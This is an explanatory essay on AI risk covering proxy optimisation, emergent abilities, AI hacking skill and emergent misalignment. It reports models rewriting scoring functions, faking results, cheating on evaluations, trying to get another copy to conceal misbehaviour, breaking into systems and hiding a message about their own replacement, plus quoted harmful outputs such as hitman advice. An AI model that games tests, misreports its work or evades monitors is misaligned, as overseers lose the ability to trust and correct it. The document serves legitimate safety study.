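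The boat did extremely well by the reward that OpenAI trained it on, whereas the CoinRun agent did badly by its own reward once the coin had moved. A careful reader of the CoastRunners scoring rules might have foreseen the boat's behaviour in the lagoon, but nobody could have found the fault in CoinRun that way, because it lay in the choice of training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of those levels, the agent became much better at going after it. But they knew which coincidence to break. A language model's training contains a vast number of coincidences, such as the one between telling the truth and telling people what they believe to be true, and developers have to guess which of them will matter.

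### What a very high score is worth

A game score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Proxies also cause trouble outside video games. *Rogue AIs*, an overview of how people might lose control of AI, describes software that used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Health services had spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software selected fewer than half as many black patients for extra care as it should have.

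This is usually called Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The saying is too strong, since many targets work tolerably well. A small calculation shows when optimising a proxy harder backfires.

Suppose developers are choosing among a huge number of candidate systems. Each has a true value, which nobody can see, and a measured score, which is the true value plus an error. The true value and the error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The developers pick a candidate that scored 4. Because the true value and the error have the same distribution and add up to 4, by symmetry each is 2 on average. The candidate is probably good, but its expected true value is only half its score.

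In this case, pushing for a higher score still helps. A score of 6 means an expected true value of 3, and a score of 10 means 5. The gap between the score and the expected true value grows, but so does the value itself. Pushing for a higher score would make the outcome worse only if some other condition also held.

The errors may have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the error follows a standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but heavy-tailed, while the true value remains normal. A candidate that scores 2 then has an expected true value of about 0.72, but this falls to 0.57 for a score of 4 and 0.20 for a score of 10. An error above 10 occurs about 3% of the time, while a true value of even 4 is extremely rare, so a huge score is probably due to a huge error. The lagoon in CoastRunners was an error of this sort.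 In that small part of the game, the score had almost nothing to do with the race, and training led the boat there because the score was so high.

The other possibility is that a candidate can influence the measurement itself. Suppose errors are normally distributed again, but one candidate in a thousand can write its own score and always writes 10, whatever its true value. An honest candidate has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of scoring 10 or more, so almost every candidate that scores 10 has tampered. Its expected true value is 0, the same as that of a candidate picked at random. Developers who settled for a score of 4 would have got an expected true value of 2. If tampering takes effort away from the real task, developers who insist on 10 do worse than picking at random.

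In the same example, developers who know roughly what an honest score looks like can avoid the problem by throwing out the tens and choosing from the rest. How well this works depends on whether they can recognise a suspicious score, which gets harder as honest scores rise.

### Cheating by language models

Circling in the lagoon was a simple case of reward hacking, and language models now do it in ways that the boat could not. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, describes examples from OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already worked out the right answer to compare with o3's. o3's program searched the computer's memory for that answer, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time. On another task, o3 replaced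 the scoring function with one that always reported success, which is the kind of tampering in the calculation above.

How often reward hacking happens depends heavily on the task. On HCAST, a large set of software tasks, METR detected it in 0.7% of o3's runs. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 did it in every run of one of these tasks. METR suggests that o3 may have hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, although those tasks may also have been harder.

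In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) collects several more measurements from that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models by having them break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters, while keeping to stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any step outside those limits as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates across 475 runs of each model.

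| Model | Task | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | HCAST software tasks | 0.7% of runs | METR |
| o3 | One RE-Bench research task | Every run | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode, a coding test | About 80% of attempts | METR, in Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro, a coding test | 63% of successes used a known solution | Cursor, in Rogero |
| GPT-5.4 | AISI hacking tasks | 14.1% of runs | The Next Web |
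| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI hacking tasks | 12.6% of runs | The Next Web |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI hacking tasks | 11.4% of runs | The Next Web |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI hacking tasks | 9.1% of runs | The Next Web |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI hacking tasks | 7.8% of runs | The Next Web |

Ranking the models from this table would be a mistake, because the testers used different definitions and looking up a known solution is less serious than rewriting the scoring software. AISI also treats its figures as minimums, because the model it used to detect cheating may have missed some. However, the five models AISI tested all faced the same tasks, and the highest rate among them was about 67 runs, against 37 for the lowest.

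Cheating also makes a model's abilities harder to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400. METR did not endorse any of these estimates, and it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating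 on tasks and fabricating research results", as quoted by R&D World.

There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning is responsible. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further training that included reinforcement learning. The models were given eight kinds of task in which they could score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model had to summarise several articles, but the file for one was empty, and the model could pass the check by inventing a summary. In every pair, the second model exploited such chances 32% to 170% more often. The increase was far larger on coding tasks, which fits the fact that much of the training consisted of coding problems. Part of the rise may reflect greater skill,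 because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

The most capable models don't consistently cheat the most, though, so skill can't be the whole explanation. AISI found no clear trend with capability, and Rogero found studies with results in both directions. AISI's explanation is that the details of a model's training matter a good deal. That is mildly encouraging, because it means developers can do something about the cheating.

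Most of this cheating has done little harm. METR called what it saw in 2025 relatively benign, partly because o3 did not hide its methods. But training a model on such tricks can make it behave badly in other ways. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to cheat on a test. AISI narrowly avoided a break-in after giving a model a test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert.

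### "But it understands what we mean"

A modern language model understands without being told that driving in circles is not winning a race. This makes the genie who ruins people by granting their wishes word for word a poor analogy for it. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point against the paperclip machine. If the danger came from machines that misunderstand us, it should be fading as they understand us better.

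The objection is right about the boat. METR concedes that the CoastRunners agent had no idea what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to play, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong. The picture of AI as a literal-minded genie is also out of date. But a system can understand what people intend without being governed by it, just as a burglar understands that the householder wants to keep the silver. Training that rewards only the score does nothing to make a system act on those intentions.

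After o3 had planned how to fake the fast program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. So o3 could recognise the cheating when asked, but it may not have done so while writing the program, and on some other tasks it reliably judged its hacks to be what the user wanted. AISI's results are even less clear. The models it tested described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and AISI allows that some of them may have misunderstood the rules. This is plausible because the test required them to break into a computer.

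A better way to tell the two explanations apart is to state the intention plainly and see whether the behaviour changes. METR did this on one research task, with 20 runs for each wording. With the original instructions, o3 planned to hack in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the figure at 80%, and asking for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended raised it to 95%. The figure was 70% when the instructions asked o3 not to reward hack, and also when they explained that scientists would use the program in Alzheimer's research. A difference of ten percentage points is only two runs. If o3 had merely misunderstood what was wanted, these additions should have prevented most of the hacking. But METR points out that the Alzheimer's story was contrived enough for o3 to see through, so o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

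Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues got a more hopeful result. When they told models not to exploit a specific feature of a task, the models exploited it substantially less often, though they did not stop. So instructions have some effect, and o3's behaviour on METR's task may be an extreme case.

Another of these eight tasks keeps the instructions fixed and changes only what the model stands to gain. The model sorts a user's email into messages to read and messages to ignore. In one message, a colleague recommends replacing an AI assistant. In half the trials, it is the user's assistant for the chat program Slack, and in the other half it is the email assistant, which is the model itself. A model that served only the user would treat both versions alike. If it hides the message about its own replacement more often, misunderstanding can't be the reason, because the user's wishes are the same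 in both cases.

The most direct test of whether a model follows the user's wishes or the score is an experiment that Rogero summarises. OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research gave o3 further training to instil particular assumptions about what users and developers preferred and what the grading program would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grading program would reward, and this tendency grew as its training went on. This is the best evidence so far that a model can have information about what people want and still act on something else, although it concerns only one model.

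None of this shows that o3 has a high score as its goal in the way that Deep Blue had checkmate. It hacked in fewer than one in a hundred HCAST runs. METR's tests also gave it no reward for its scores, so it was repeating something that had probably been rewarded in training. The hacking looks more like a habit triggered by certain situations, such as having a scoring program in plain view. It combines the faults of the boat and the coin, because training rewarded the wrong thing and the model then kept doing it where it brought no reward. For the argument about AI turning on people, such a habit is less alarming than a steady goal, because it does not give a system reasons to plan ahead or resist correction.

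Developers could try to train the cheating away by penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it. METR warns that this rewards undetected cheating as well as honest work, and OpenAI has found that models trained this way sometimes just cheat more subtly. METR was therefore partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so easy to see, even though the incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Outside testers would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether a model had stopped misbehaving or learned to hide it, and the usual pre-release tests do not give them that access.

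## Skills that appear without warning: arithmetic, mathematics and hacking

A wrong goal is more dangerous in a system that can do things its makers never prepared for. A locked-down computer that would contain one AI agent may not contain another that is better at hacking. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether new skills arrive without warning, a debate that began with simple arithmetic.

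*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of tasks on which language models seemed to improve suddenly as they grew. One test covered three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost every problem wrong. Larger versions, trained with many times more computing power, did hardly any better until accuracy jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores.

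They also describe a test in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training was the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google then built PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and no such change in design, and it did clearly better than guessing. GPT-3's developers had mistaken the missing skill for a limit of their kind of model, but a larger model of that kind was enough to gain it.

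### Marks for whole answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. Language models write in *tokens*, chunks of text such as a short word or a few digits. Suppose the answer to a sum is five tokens long and earns a mark only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵.

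| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Counting wrong tokens would show a model improving steadily, but marking whole answers would show it jumping from rarely getting the sums right to usually getting them right. A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because with only 20 questions the weakest model here has about an even chance of scoring zero, which looks like having no ability at all.

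Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they kept the models' answers but changed the marking to count wrong tokens, performance improved gradually with model size instead of jumping. When they kept the strict marking but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two ways of marking, both all-or-nothing. They also deliberately produced a jump in a network that recognised handwritten characters. It improved gradually with size when they scored one character at a time, but abruptly when it had to get several in a row right.

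An article from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about this. The paper itself concludes only that some of the claimed abilities seem to be mirages, and it explicitly allows that language models may have real emergent abilities too. Wei and colleagues had already raised the marking problem themselves. On six of their tasks, the probability that models gave to the right answer was improving while their scores were still flat, but the researchers could not tell from this when the scores would rise sharply.

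The explanation also does not solve the practical problem. An accountant cannot use a sum with only four of its five digits correct. Errors matter more for agents, whose work has many steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, finishes a 50-step job about 8% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 95%. Real agents often notice and fix their mistakes, so these figures understate how often they finish long jobs, but they show how a small gain in reliability can make a useless agent useful. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about policy, where the measure that matters in practice may itself be all-or-nothing.

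An attacker needs a whole answer too, but can often try again. A method that works 3% of the time has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries. When trying again takes little effort and success is easy to recognise, an ability can become dangerous while its score still looks negligible. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that testers should measure small improvements, partly because small improvements can do harm.

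### Jumps that remain

Some jumps remain even when researchers use a finer measure, so marking can't be the whole explanation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They compared the models by *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. On eight sets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed. A loss of 2.2 means that a model gives the correct next token a probability of roughly 11%, on a geometric average.

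Du and colleagues repeated the measurement on the exam questions using the probability each model gave to the right option, which can rise gradually. That probability also stayed flat and then climbed. Another fine-grained measure, the Brier score, had begun to improve earlier, but this doesn't necessarily support Schaeffer, because the Brier score can improve without the model giving the right option a higher probability. For example, a model that gives 25% to the right option and 75% to one wrong option has a worse Brier score than a model that gives 25% to each of the four options.

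The most detailed evidence comes from very small models, where researchers can track how a skill develops. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models of five sizes, each trained ten times from different random starting points. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. After the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8 again, the model should give 9. The probability it gave to 9 was tiny for much of the training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The researchers traced this to *attention patterns*, which control the earlier tokens the network draws on at each point. When they transplanted the relevant patterns from the later copy into the earlier one, the earlier copy gained most of the skill.

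Larger models learned such tasks sooner on average, but the timing varied between training runs, and some of the smaller models never learned to continue the sequence. Two models of the same size and design can therefore end up with different skills by chance. These models had at most 410 million parameters, and nobody has shown that a skill such as hacking depends on a few attention patterns in this way. Still, strict marking cannot explain the jump, because the measure was a continuous probability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some sudden abilities but not others, and this evidence supports that conclusion.

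Overall progress can be smooth even if individual skills appear abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis that language models learn many small sub-skills, each in a jump. The average over thousands of such jumps would rise smoothly, but a task that needed five particular sub-skills would stay out of reach until the model had learned all five.

### Forecasting a skill before it arrives

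A skill is hardest to forecast when every existing model lacks it, because the scores are all zero and there is no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues found a way to forecast such skills. They took models too weak to do a task and *fine-tuned* them, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning lets models begin to improve at the task at a lower level of general ability, and more examples lower that level further. By varying the number of examples, the researchers could estimate the level at which a model would manage the task with almost no examples.

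Using only models with 3 billion parameters, Snell and colleagues correctly predicted when larger models would begin to improve on four tests. Their predictions reached models trained with 1.9 to 4.3 times as much computing power. The computing power behind large training runs has doubled about every nine months, according to figures cited in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). At that pace, the method would give eight to 19 months' warning. That would be useful, but Snell and colleagues think high-stakes cases may need much more. The estimate also leaves out other ways models now improve, such as further reinforcement learning.

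A simpler warning system would sound an alarm when the pretraining loss reaches a known threshold. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) expresses the hope that researchers will find such thresholds for abilities like strategic planning. Du's figure of 2.2, however, applies to one body of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, so another developer could not simply adopt it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that changing only the text used to measure the loss can reverse which of two sets of training data looks better. They also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. Some of the others showed sudden jumps, while on others models got worse as they grew or the scores were too noisy to show any trend.

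*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, September 2026) did much better on a narrower problem. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points, and watched for an internal component that a particular copying skill builds on. Its appearance predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models would acquire the skill, typically with about 15% of the training still to go before the skill arrived. Howe then tested for false alarms with an artificial language in which the component was useful for something else and the skill could not develop. The simple warning sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs, while a stricter rule that combined several signs gave none. The method requires that researchers have already identified the skill and understand its precursor, and Howe claims it only for small models.

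Forecasters have done surprisingly well by extending public trends without looking inside the models. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted agents' test scores from release dates by extending the trend in how highly people rated the best chatbots, then working out which scores usually went with each rating. Their central forecast was that the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, around March 2026. Bennett (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Preview* that Anthropic's model of that name, announced on 7 April, scored 93.9%. The forecast date was almost exactly right, but the older models in Bennett's comparison scored about 81%, below the 87% forecast for January, so the final rise came in one jump.

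The same forecast was too slow about hacking. It predicted a score of 90% on Cybench, a set of security exercises, around December 2026, with a 95% range starting in April 2026. By April, according to *Section 3*, a summary of that chapter of Anthropic's safety document for Mythos Preview, the model had saturated nearly all existing cybersecurity tests. If Cybench was among them, the skill arrived about eight months before the central forecast, at the early end of the range.

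METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached roughly an hour by early 2025. At that rate, it would have reached a little under five hours by the middle of 2026. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR did not endorse, was 11.3 hours, more than twice as long. Growth continued and was, if anything, faster than the trend predicted. But a time horizon is an average over many tasks, so it can't be used to predict which new task will matter.

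### What exactly comes as a surprise

People who disagree about whether AI progress is surprising are often talking about different things. Developers can misjudge how fast models will improve overall, when a particular skill will appear, what users will get a model to do after its release, or what many agents will do together. They can predict one of these correctly and still misjudge the others.

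The overall trend has been the easiest to predict. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. Anthropic's index, by contrast, began rising faster around Mythos Preview, at between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on when the change is taken to have begun. Part of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of tests hard enough to measure the model.

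Scores on particular skills can rise quickly. On the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, Bennett reports, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3% and Mythos Preview 97.6%. FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, has a longer record. Epoch AI keeps its very hard mathematics problems private, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) give the scores in between.

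| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% | Original | QbitAI |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected | Digital Applied |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected | QbitAI |

This surprised people betting on it. In May 2026, traders in *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a play-money forecasting market on Manifold, gave only a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. They thought a score between 60% and 70% was most likely.

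The forecasters could have done better with a simple calculation. Test scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again near the top. A forecaster can straighten this curve by using the odds of solving a problem, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Between July 2025 and March 2026 those odds rose from 0.05 to 0.61, or about 36% a month. Continuing at the same rate would have given a score of about 79% in September and 91% by the end of December. These figures were still too low, but much closer than the market's. The calculation is easy to do in hindsight, and the starting score of 5% represents only two or three problems. Still, it suggests that a skill can look sudden mainly because people extend a curve as if it were a straight line.

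Some of the jump between March and June also came from corrections to the test. Digital Applied reports that Epoch AI found small but critical errors in 42% of the original FrontierMath problems, and that fixing them raised scores across the board. A model that solves a faulty problem correctly may get no credit. OpenAI's access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems is a less likely explanation, because GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 OpenAI had not seen.

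Users can also find abilities in a model that its developers have already tested and released. When Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few simple tools, it solved about 33% of the SWE-bench Verified problems. It solved 62% with the best publicly known set of tools and instructions. According to AgentWiki, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 19% on Tier 4, while Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a system that coordinates several agents, scored 48%. Sometimes a change of wording is enough. Wei and colleagues describe how researchers got better answers to mathematical word problems by having models write out intermediate steps. This helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, so testing it on a small model would not have shown that it helps a large one.

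A test of one agent may also miss what many agents do together. During the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, for example, agents cooperated though no one had planned it.

### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability is a clear recent example of a dangerous skill that a model's makers did not set out to produce. The model could find unknown security faults in software and write working attacks on them with little human guidance. Anthropic described "a striking leap" in the model's scores on many tests compared with Claude Opus 4.6. The company did not release the model to the public. It gave access only to selected partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and repair faults in their own software first.

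Anthropic's security researchers wrote that they had not explicitly trained the model to have these abilities, which they called "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, but this does not follow from Anthropic's wording. A developer can include a lot of security material in a model's training without aiming to produce a hacker. Any enormous collection of code used for training also contains many security flaws and their fixes, and a model that learns to find flaws in order to fix them has most of the skill needed to exploit them.

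*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes sharp improvements from abilities that nobody specifically trained for, two things people often confuse. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product, but the AI Security Institute, which has tracked such skills since 2023, judged the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. In the institute's tests, Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. Anyone who had followed the institute's earlier results could have expected a capable AI hacker before long, though perhaps not in April 2026.

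### Looking for dangers on a list

Anthropic caught this skill before release because hacking was already on its list of things to test. Its testers would have checked for it even if nobody had foreseen that better programming would make the model a better hacker. Safety testing is meant to work this way, but it depends on somebody having put the danger on the list. Snell's method of forecasting requires a task on which to fine-tune, Howe's requires a named skill, and projecting a trend requires a test that somebody has already run on earlier models. These methods can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought of. Changes in a model's character are even harder to list in advance than changes in its skills.

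Even the listed dangers get harder to measure as models improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that progress is outpacing the evaluations designed to measure it. Once a model gets full marks on a test, testers can't tell how far its abilities extend beyond the test. They then have to run more realistic trials, which take longer and can cause accidents if the model is more capable than the trial allows for.

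The opposing view is that developers don't need to foresee every skill so long as overall progress is steady. If Google DeepMind's index is a good guide, the next model will probably be somewhat better than the last one rather than different in kind. Its predecessor will already have shown weaker versions of most of its skills, giving people some time to respond. The history of hacking skill largely supports this, as does the success of simple trends at predicting test scores. A developer that finds something alarming can also delay release, as Anthropic did.

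This is a good argument against expecting a harmless chatbot to be followed by an all-powerful machine. It is less reassuring about particular skills, because one can improve suddenly while the average rises steadily. Hacking skill exceeded even Kapoor and Narayanan's expectations. There may also be little time to prepare. In September 2026, five months after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's partners had at most five months to repair their software before another company began releasing a comparably skilled model to the public.

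## Insecure code: how one narrow lesson changed a model's behaviour

Training can change how a model treats people in situations that the training didn't cover. Early in 2025, researchers fine-tuned language models to write insecure computer code and found that the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour more broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) mentions a survey in which experts failed to predict the result.

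### Six thousand bad programs

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of 6,000 requests for programming help. Each reply was code with a security hole, with no warning or explanation. In one example, the request is for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets every user of the computer alter the copy. After training on this material, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

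The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions on other subjects. When a user was bored, it suggested searching the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy. It advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider a hitman, and it offered the philosophical thought that AIs should enslave humans. A second model graded each answer for harm. By this measure, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before the extra training. The newer GPT-4.1 did so about half the time, and weaker models hardly ever did.

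The new training may have worn away the old safety training, as Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, but that can't fully explain the change in behaviour. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, whereas models that Betley and colleagues had trained to accept such requests did not turn hostile in ordinary conversation. The effect also appeared in a model that had only learned to predict text, and so had no safety training to lose, although the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task to get an answer from it.

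### The same code for a better reason

In the most informative control, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for code with security holes for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Models trained on this version did not show similar misalignment. Since the replies were the same in both cases, learning to write bad code can't by itself have made the models hostile. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intention the replies seem to express. A helpful teacher's assistant would write insecure code for a lesson, but someone who gives it to a trusting beginner without saying so probably means harm.

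Insecure code is stronger evidence of malice when the user didn't ask for it, as an example with invented numbers shows. A reader thinks an assistant is 99% likely to be helpful and 1% likely to be malicious. A helpful assistant puts an unrequested security hole in one reply in 1,000, and a malicious one does so in half of its replies. The probability that the assistant is helpful and writes such a hole in a given reply is 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.001. The probability that it is malicious and writes one is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. After seeing one such hole, the reader should therefore think the assistant is about 83% likely to be malicious. But if the user had asked for the hole, and both kinds of assistant would have supplied it 90% of the time, the probability of malice would stay at 1%.

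Training does not carry out this sum. Taken literally, the sum would also predict too much misbehaviour, because after 6,000 examples the reader would be practically certain of malice, while GPT-4o misbehaved in only a fifth of its answers. Still, it helps explain the control result and a later experiment that involved no training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers showed a model eight examples of bad financial or sports advice before asking it other questions. When the examples appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, 32% to 34% of its new answers were misaligned, compared with about 1% when the same advice appeared as documents to read. The model might have been inferring its character from what looked like its own past answers, or it might just have been continuing the pattern.

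*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found some misalignment in the teaching control too. The study retested models trained on the teaching version, adding text about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes to the eight questions. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with the added text and almost never without it. GPT-4o gave them only 0.3% of the time with the added text. Including a good reason for the code in training had kept the bad behaviour out of ordinary conversation, but in GPT-4.1 some of it still appeared when the prompt used wording similar to that in the training data.

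### A villain inside the network

Researchers at OpenAI looked for the supposed character inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first showed that training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on insecure code. When a user needed money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank.

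They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into many features, some of which people can recognise as representing a topic or a tone. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They gave the same questions to GPT-4o before and after the bad training, and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Next they artificially increased each feature's activity in the original model to see whether the model began to misbehave. Further tests of this kind narrowed these to ten features that strongly affected misalignment.

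The researchers named the most powerful of the ten features the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and turning it down suppressed the fine-tuned models' bad answers. This is much better evidence of cause than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour followed. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

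Wang and colleagues propose that a network has to learn how many kinds of people talk, including villains, in order to predict human writing. Fine-tuning it on bad advice then strengthens the villain patterns it has already learned, because they make bad advice more likely. On this account, the villains' other behaviour becomes more likely too. Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that misbehaving generally is a more stable and efficient solution, which gives a reason why training would favour it.

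One OpenAI experiment fits this account particularly well. Researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model still became broadly misaligned, even though it received only scores and had no example answers to copy. In its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

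The word "persona" may suggest more than the evidence supports. People chose the label after looking at the texts that activated the feature, and different features governed different kinds of bad behaviour, so no single persona explains all of it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds Betley's talk of a malicious persona vague. It looks instead at how similarly the original model represents the training examples and the other situations, which might make the spread of bad behaviour less mysterious. A persona is also not a goal. Betley and colleagues themselves describe the behaviour, such as recommending a hitman to one user and slavery to another, as diffuse and not directed at any goal. They also warn that their questions may not predict whether a model would do harm in practice.

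### How large the effect is, and how long it lasts

The size of the effect varies widely between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight openly available models on 13 sets of bad examples and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for the worst possible. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The second figure may be weak evidence about that model's character, because the training method left much of its unusual network unchanged. Larger models were not consistently worse, which is in tension with Betley's finding that the effect grows with ability.

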